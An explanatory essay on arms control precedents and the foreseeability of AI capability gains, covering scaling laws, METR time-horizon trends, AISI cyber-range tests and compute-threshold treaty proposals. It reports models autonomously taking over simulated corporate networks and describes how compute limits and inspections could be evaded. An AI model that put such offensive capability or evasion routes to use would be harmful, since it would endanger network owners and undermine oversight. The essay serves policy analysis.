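A 1977 treaty bans the climatic warfare that von Neumann had feared. Its members may not manipulate natural processes for hostile purposes if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The weapon was already partly real by then, because American aircraft had seeded clouds over enemy supply routes in Southeast Asia from 1967 to 1972 to try to prolong the rains. How well this worked is doubtful.

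The treaty expressly allows peaceful uses, and meteorologists have carried on as before. Governments thus dealt with von Neumann's worry without restricting atmospheric research. No state is known to have broken the treaty in nearly fifty years, but the ban has not been seriously tested, because no state knows how to redirect the climate against an enemy.

The ban on blinding lasers came closer to affecting a real weapon. By 1995 the US Army had developed portable lasers that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering a similar device for sale. That year governments agreed to ban laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, and are still allowed to dazzle people temporarily.

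CNAS thinks the narrow scope of the 1995 ban on blinding lasers helped it succeed, because armies could get nearly the same effect without blinding anyone. It also finds that advance bans are more likely to succeed if they cover a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details, which drafters are unlikely to predict. If the ban had limited a laser's power, engineers might have found a way to blind people with a weaker one.

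The negotiators of the two bans knew that rain could hinder an army and that a laser could blind a soldier. A reviewer of research would also have had to know which advances in meteorology or optics would make better weapons possible, but the negotiators did not need to know this.

### Telling weapons from civilian technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) offer a more general explanation of which arms agreements succeed. They argue that every agreement has to provide enough information to expose cheating, but not so much that a rival learns other secrets. How hard this is depends on two features of the technology:

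- **How easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones.** If they look alike, states need closer inspection.
- **How widely armies and industry use it.** If it is everywhere, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many other things.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 military technologies by these features. Some changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases.

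| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships. States often agree, but limit inspections or do without them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear materials. Agreement is possible with close inspection | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

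Nuclear plant inspections fit this pattern well. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing, but they learn little there about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets. They did not mention any wider military danger, and they saw an advantage in showing Moscow that they had no secret bomb.

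Missiles became easier to control as they developed. In 1964 a proposed freeze failed because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, and refused the inspections the Americans wanted. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and launched from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

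Satellites, by contrast, became harder to control. In the 1960s American intelligence officers could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly easily, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. Later spacecraft could approach a satellite to repair it, which meant they could also destroy it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A planner in 1965 who expected missiles to stay hard to control and space to stay easy would have been wrong about both.

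The theory is harder to refute than it should be. Biology is one of the five cases in the worst group, yet it has a treaty with 189 members. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory too, because the treaty's verification is so weak. The Soviet programme is good evidence for their reading, but the treaty should still count somewhat against a theory that predicted none. To their credit, they left out technologies such as cryptography that are not weapons in themselves, although most would have fallen in the worst group and made their result look stronger.

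Their categories also describe weapons that already exist, so an unforeseen weapon cannot be placed in the table. But officials can often tell in advance whether the field it might come from has many civilian uses, and whether the field's civilian and military laboratories look alike from outside.

### Did governments give up anything they wanted?

CNAS considers a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states accept limits on it, and finds that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. Attempts to restrict submarine warfare and the bombing of cities broke down in wartime because the rules interfered with how armed forces fought.

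Biological weapons fit this pattern. Canada, France and Britain closed their programmes in the 1950s, according to NTI. President Nixon unconditionally renounced American biological weapons in November 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. For these countries the convention largely confirmed a decision they had already made, while the Soviet Union still wanted the weapons and kept them.

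Chemical weapons are harder to reconcile with the view that states only ban useless weapons. CNAS points out that the mere threat of gas forces enemy soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. The United States and Russia had spent heavily on the stockpiles they destroyed. But they gave them up after the Cold War, when both had nuclear weapons and neither expected a chemical war with the other.

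It is also hard to know what states would have wanted without the rules. CNAS traces the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons to ancient prohibitions on poison, and finds that one successful ban often makes the next one easier. Decades of prohibition may have made a weapon shameful to own and awkward to train with, so a government's lack of interest in it today may be partly due to the ban. Still, none of these cases shows an arms treaty keeping a major power from a weapon it believed would win a war.

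Governments that ban an unforeseen weapon do not know what they are giving up. CNAS thinks an early ban is easier in one way, because no army depends on the weapon yet and no department will fight to keep it. But a government may refuse to renounce a weapon that could prove decisive. A purpose-based ban on a whole class of weapons avoids some of the bargaining, because the states that joined it have already renounced the next weapon in the class before anyone knows how good it would be.

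### Research stays legal

In July 1969 Britain proposed a biological weapons treaty that would have forbidden research aimed at producing the weapons. The final treaty's list of forbidden activities begins with development and does not mention research. A scientist may study a deadly microbe to make a vaccine, and a government that wants a weapon can describe much of its early work as vaccine research.

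The other agreements also permit research. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country may hold up to a tonne of the most strictly controlled chemicals for research, medicine and protection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees its members the right to do nuclear research for peaceful purposes, and the ban on blinding lasers does not restrict the study of lasers. The understanding on centrifuges did restrict research, as atomic secrecy had done, but to do this officials had to know already what they feared.

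This freedom is a large part of why so many governments could accept the treaties, but it also limits what the treaties can prevent. If all of them had been in force at the time, Schrader could still have made tabun while looking for an insecticide, and the team in Canberra could still have made its mousepox virus. The treaties would have applied only when somebody decided to turn the result into a weapon.

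## How foreseeable are capability gains in AI research?

Capability gains, meaning increases in what AI systems can do, look easier to foresee than discoveries in chemistry or physics. Schrader had no way to calculate how poisonous his next insecticide would be, whereas companies that train AI models can calculate a model's average error before they pay for the training run, and outside testers chart the progress of finished models month by month. But developers are much worse at predicting a model's general ability than its average error, and worse still at predicting a particular skill, such as breaking into a computer network.

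### Average error

A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in a huge body of text. If it gave the right token a probability p, it receives a penalty of −ln p, so a confident correct guess costs almost nothing. Researchers call the average penalty the loss. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues showed that loss falls predictably as models grow. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results, known as a scaling law:

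L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the predicted loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from its limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants that make the formula fit the experiments.

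The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues' best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much data, would need about 100 times the computation. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81.

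Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the published constants fitted them badly. The 2022 paper had rounded b too heavily, and its fitting program had stopped too early. Its reported margins of error were also so small that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected constants give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the larger model. They also raise E to 1.82, so no model of this kind, however large, could reach the 1.81 in the example. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness in the 2022 formula, which became less accurate as the gap in computation between the small models and the large one grew.

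These errors are small by the standards of most forecasting, but a given loss is hard to interpret. A model with a loss of 1.94 typically gives the actual next token a probability of about 14 per cent, because e to the power of −1.94 is 0.14. For a larger model with a loss of 1.81, the probability is about 16 per cent. Nobody can tell from those two numbers whether the larger model has learned to find flaws in a web server. The loss is an average over recipes, court judgments and computer code, so a big improvement on the few passages that matter to an attacker may barely change it.

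The 2022 formula also covers only the initial training on text. Companies then train models further on tasks whose answers a program can check, a method called reinforcement learning. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits this method with gains in coding and mathematics.

### General ability

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how difficult each test is and how able each model is, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4, which the AI company OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and the company's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scores 167. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

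Progress inside the companies may have been less steady. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that share very uncertain too.

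The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic has not released. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

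METR's own measure of ability is the time horizon. Its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long they take. They then fit a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time a person needs for it, and k describes how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, since the model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

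*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks. These estimates ranged from under four minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate depended heavily on the starting year.

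| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | Growth over two years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | About 300 times |

A forecaster in January 2026 could have defended any of these three rates. All of them imply large gains, but the sizes differ widely. Starting from 320 minutes, the slowest rate gives tasks of about 70 hours after two years, and the fastest gives nearly 1,600 hours, most of a working year.

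Time horizons are also an uneven unit of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length goes from two minutes to thirty. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. If he is right, a straight line on a chart describes results on one set of tests, and the underlying ability could be speeding up or slowing down.

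### Running out of tasks

Testers can measure a model's time horizon only if they have tasks that the model sometimes fails. Once it completes nearly every task, they know that the horizon is long but have to guess how long. In January, METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. In May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

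Longer tasks take a long time to make because experts must be hired to work on each one for days or weeks, and then other experts must repeat the work to show how much people vary. If horizons double about every four months, a new set of tasks may be nearly out of date by the time it is ready.

METR released an update with much longer tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When asked to design new tests for AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

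METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to several fields, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar trends but very different time horizons. Officials who know the general pace of progress therefore still have to find out how good models already are at the skill they are worried about.

### Do skills appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that larger models had, smaller ones lacked, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, could do almost no three-digit addition, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better. If militarily useful skills appeared this way, tests on today's models would give little warning of what the next ones could do.

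Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps in ability came mostly from how the tests were scored. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for near misses. When the researchers gave partial credit, performance improved smoothly.

A simulated cyberattack shows why both sides had a point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a model of a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, described in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Suppose that a model has the same chance s of completing each step and fails completely if it fails once. Its chance of finishing is

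s³²

If s, the model's success rate on each step, is 90 per cent, the model completes about one attack in 29. If s rises to 98 per cent, it completes slightly more than half. Real attackers can retry a step, so the true increase is more gradual. But a tester who scored individual steps would have seen a modest improvement coming, while a defender who counted only finished attacks, which cause the damage, would have seen a sudden one.

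Developers have had some success predicting a model's skills before training it. OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems. The forecasts were good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. In 2025, however, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results on many skills and found a smooth, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

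This kind of forecast requires a test for the skill and smaller models that already pass it occasionally. Neither exists for a skill nobody has thought of, so the method works least well for the surprises that matter most to controlling research.

### How well did testers foresee cyberattacks?

Cyber skills are a good test case because armies want them and AISI has measured them since 2023. In early 2024, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level tasks. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they completed half. Anyone following these results could have expected models to keep improving.

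The rate was harder to judge. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, at a success rate of 80 per cent. With a doubling time of T months, growth over two years is

2^(24/T)

Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives three doublings, or growth of 8 times, while the revised estimate of 4.7 months gives about 5.1 doublings, or growth of about 34 times. Leaving out any single model moved the revised estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the revision did not depend on one unusual model.

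Then two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either rate implied. AISI could not tell whether they had started a faster trend or were exceptions to the old one. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and it had to limit how much text a model could process on each attempt. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

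Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, in its own report on the model, described a "striking leap" in test scores over its predecessor. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* and Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* both report that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for cyberattacks, and that these skills followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

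If so, a reviewer who read Anthropic's training plan for signs of a cyber weapon would have found none, just as the NSA found no sign of RSA in Rivest's grant application. But the reviewer would have had better clues than the NSA. Much of an attacker's work is reading code closely and noticing what its author missed, so the reviewer could expect a better programmer to be a better attacker too. Sceptics also question how unusual the leap was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If they are right, the gain is less mysterious, but it is still just as worrying because two companies reached it at about the same time.

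AISI was surprised again when two models solved a test it had built to last. Its staff had spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than their earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the institute as caught off guard. The Astra models had done original security research during the runs, something AISI had not seen before.

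Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. The network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were disabled. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum, because the models might have done better with a larger budget or human guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

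The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had expected a model to solve the computer security test until the following year, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. The forecast may have been wrong by only a few months, a much smaller error than in most of the military forecasts made decades ahead. But the test was never useful for distinguishing between the best models.

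The gain was also uneven. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 per cent on challenges classed as easy and from 17 to 39 per cent on those classed as hard. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class. Sol had done slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so human judgements of difficulty are an imperfect guide to what a model will learn next.

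Even after building a model, a company can take a while to determine how capable it is. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" cyber class if the model can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level of capability. It put Astra in that class on 1 September, two days before it began to release the model.

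### The forecasters' record

AI models have mostly improved on tests faster than experts expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave it a 2.3 per cent chance. Two AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

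People who study AI models closely have also underestimated their progress. One group measured the length of the tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning. The group's median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028, and it expected thirty minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the group estimates that Astra can probably already manage 15 to 40 minutes, although Astra did so well that the tasks could barely measure its ability. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

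Other forecasts have predicted progress that was too fast, at least on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the METR trend and the original *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than either would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic because it had not published enough. The comparison is still valuable because nobody had chosen these tasks for being easy to score.

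Naam thinks *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast, while Mowshowitz puts METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of that forecast. Naam is judging by the length of real tasks that a model can finish, whereas Mowshowitz is judging by how quickly a company improves its models' scores on well-defined tasks. A company could improve those scores much faster while its staff still had to step in when the models failed at messy, partly specified work.

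Forecasts of a slowdown are harder to judge. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. METR's November update found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but exponential growth can be slower than before. The prediction also covers 2027.

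Models have tended to pass tests sooner than people expected, but to take longer than expected to get from passing tests to doing a whole job. Which mistake matters more for a weapon depends on the work involved. Breaking into a network resembles a test, because the attacker quickly finds out whether a method has worked and can try again. Forecasts are therefore more likely to predict cyberattack capabilities too late. Planning a military campaign depends on judgement and gives few chances to practise, so forecasts based on test scores could easily predict that capability too early.

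### How far ahead can anyone see?

A small error in the estimated growth rate causes a large error in the predicted date of a capability. Suppose an attack becomes practical when models can handle tasks 32 times as long as today's, which is five doublings away. That would take 40 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but about 23.5 months at the rate it estimated in February 2026. Three months of new data would have shortened the expected wait by more than 16 months, even though the attack still required the same capability.

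Developers can best predict a model's average error, which they can estimate before training begins, even if the model needs a hundred times the computation of earlier ones. But they cannot tell from the average error which skills the model will have. Overall ability will very probably keep rising for at least the next year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Beyond about two years, equally reasonable projections of the same trend differ more than twentyfold.

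How foreseeable a particular skill is depends on whether anyone is testing for it. AISI's results indicated in general terms, at least two years ahead, that models would become useful for cyberattacks, but they gave only months of notice, and sometimes none, of when a model would be able to complete a given attack. If nobody has a test for a skill, the first evidence of it may come from someone using the finished model.

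## Does that foreseeability make AI research controllable?

Anyone who has the training plan for an AI model can work out how much computing power it needs, and can expect a much bigger model to be more capable in general. They can't tell from the plan whether the model will be able to break into a well-defended network, but a government could still restrict the largest training runs, or models that pass certain tests, without naming the weapon it fears. Reviewers of chemistry and biology research have never had a measure as convenient as computing power.

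### Counting operations before training starts

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. For an ordinary language model, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, and a model with ten times as many parameters and tokens would take 5.9 × 10²⁵. The company knows this before training begins, because it has to book the chips.

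The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed this threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Developers can try to persuade the Commission that a model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add smaller models that it considers just as capable. Officials use the threshold to choose which models to examine first, and developers can legally exceed it.

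Large training runs are also hard to hide. They need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of manufacturers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). A government that tracks these chips is using input control, much as nuclear inspectors do when they track uranium.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

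The number of operations is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would rather limit ability directly, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before it is trained.

Developers use capability thresholds, but apply them mostly after training. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests each model for it, and adds safeguards or withholds the model if it finds it. OpenAI's "Critical" cyber class works this way. These thresholds track the danger more closely than a count of computing operations does, but the model already exists by the time the test results arrive, so a spy can steal it.

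On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed industry-wide thresholds. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed blocking the training or release of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He prefers this to a cap on computing power. He suggested no specific levels and wants a qualified agency to choose them.

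OpenAI was more specific about the measure. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to base thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. If L is a model's loss, then

perplexity = eᴸ

A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.81 gives a perplexity of about 6.1.

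Developers can forecast loss, so they could plan for a perplexity threshold unusually well. But perplexity is as poor a guide to particular skills as loss is. Scores are also comparable only if every company measures perplexity on the same text and in the same way. OpenAI wants the requirements for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which perplexity does not measure.

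### A draft agreement to halt

The plan by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto. The limits on training are:

- **Above 10²⁴ operations,** states must prohibit the run.
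- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴,** the developer must show its code and data to the coalition, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Below 10²²,** anyone may train a model without asking.
- **For further training of models that already exist,** the limit is 10²³.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would have been illegal under the limit Scher and colleagues propose. They set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

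The draft would also require any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move to a declared site within 120 days. Inspectors would watch the chips with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also visit suspicious sites elsewhere at 24 hours' notice, up to twenty times a year in each country. But each visit would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection at home, just as the Soviet Union could have blocked an investigation of its biological weapons. To compensate, the draft would let both countries run their own intelligence operations to check on each other.

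Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This avoids a problem that weakened the biological weapons treaty, under which a government could describe weapons work as vaccine research. An AI inspector would only have to establish how many operations a training run used, without judging anyone's intentions.

The draft also restricts research. States would have to control or prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, that spreads training across unmonitored sites, or that improves AI chips. They could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum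 to whistleblowers.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. An intelligence agency could probably keep track of a few hundred people. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

The draft has good precedents for numerical limits. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and in 1922 the naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher and colleagues cite American atomic secrecy, the export rules on cryptography and the Asilomar conference as precedents for the ban on research. They caution that a precedent shows only that states can set up a mechanism, not that it will work. That caution applies especially to the research precedents, since the export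 rules had little effect on research, the Asilomar pause was short, and atomic secrecy became law only after the bomb existed.

### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that let developers reach the same AI capability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took C₀ operations will take, after t years,

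C₀ ÷ rᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a yearly factor of 3, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. That study estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that the factor was about 4. Scher later suggested, in a quick analysis, that it might be as high as 60 for matching a capability that someone else has already reached. That last figure is very uncertain, but regulators should worry about this case because the people who evade a limit are likely to be imitators.

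The next table shows what happens to a model that first took 10²⁵ operations to train, which is the EU's threshold. The times are for 16 H100s running constantly at full speed, the largest cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

| Years later | Operations if r = 3 | Time on 16 H100s | Operations if r = 6 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 20 years | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
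| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 years | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years | 2.8 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months | 4.6 × 10²² | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 3 months | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

Real training takes longer, because chips seldom run at full speed and a small cluster may not have enough memory for a large model. But even if it took several times longer, after four years a small company could develop a capability that once needed a huge data centre. At the faster rate, the run would also fall below 10²² operations, so nobody would have to report it.

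The EU's threshold already has this problem. Training DeepSeek-R1, another of the strongest models of early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the number at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The Commission can lower the threshold or add individual models. But each time it lowers the threshold, the rules cover more harmless projects, and officials have to identify the dangerous ones by some other means.

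The draft agreement responds by banning the research behind algorithmic progress. The control on chips will therefore last only if the control on research also works, and reviewers must again judge which research is dangerous. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, shows how hard that judgment is. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 were mainly trying to improve machine translation. Their larger model took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations to train, less than 1/400 of the level at which the draft would require any monitoring.

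The list of approved methods would stop a developer from using a new design in a medium-sized run, even if no inspector understood why it was better. This is blanket control, which requires no foresight. But a researcher could discover the design in a small unmonitored experiment and pass it to a government that had not signed the agreement.

The draft's focus on new training has also become dated. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was enough to watch for new training, because existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI research much just by running. METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. Scher and colleagues had warned that checking what a running model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. If METR is right, an agreement signed now would need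 inspectors to check what running models are working on, which is more invasive.

### Copies, rivals and armies

A limit on training does not affect models that people can already download. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published many of them for anyone to run. Scher and colleagues think it is not feasible to stop people from using the published models.

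Newer models also spread quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by about three months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a dangerous capability first becomes credible when a leading company demonstrates it, governments will probably have less than a year's warning before it spreads. The United States took longer than that to replace its policy on gain-of-function research, even though that policy only had to bind the country's own scientists.

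Governments also cannot easily restrict military AI while leaving civilian AI alone, because a company may sell the same model to hospitals and to an air force. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and finds AI harder to control on every dimension. The reasons it gives include the overlap between military and civilian uses, low barriers to entry, and economic and military demand for the same systems.

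Dasdan goes too far in calling verification impossible, because a large data centre is much easier to find than a secret biology laboratory. But an inspector who finds the data centre cannot tell from its chips whether they are training a customer-service assistant or a system that plans air raids. AI has many uses, and its military and civilian forms look alike. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no arms agreements on technologies with both of these features.

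Controls on chips also depend on governments enforcing them. AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with close military ties bought Nvidia's H200 chips from a local supplier, although the university had been on an American trade blacklist since 2001. It also reports that President Trump had approved a crackdown on suspected chip smuggling three times during the year, and that his Commerce Secretary had not carried it out.

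### A foreseen advantage is a reason to race

Suppose that two rival states consider holding back. Let S be what each gains if both do so, L what one loses if it holds back alone, and d the chance that its rival secretly carries on. Holding back is worth it if (1 − d)S > dL, which is the same as

d < S ÷ (S + L)

If S and L are equal, a state can accept up to a 50 per cent chance that its rival is cheating. If L is nine times as large as S, it can accept only 10 per cent, so the inspections have to be much better.

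Predictable progress increases L. In 1939 no government knew whether an atomic bomb was possible, so falling behind in fission research did not look like a very large loss. A government today can estimate from a chart of AI progress how far behind a two-year pause would leave it. Scaling laws also make the investment less risky, because a company can use them to predict that a bigger model will at least make fewer errors on average.

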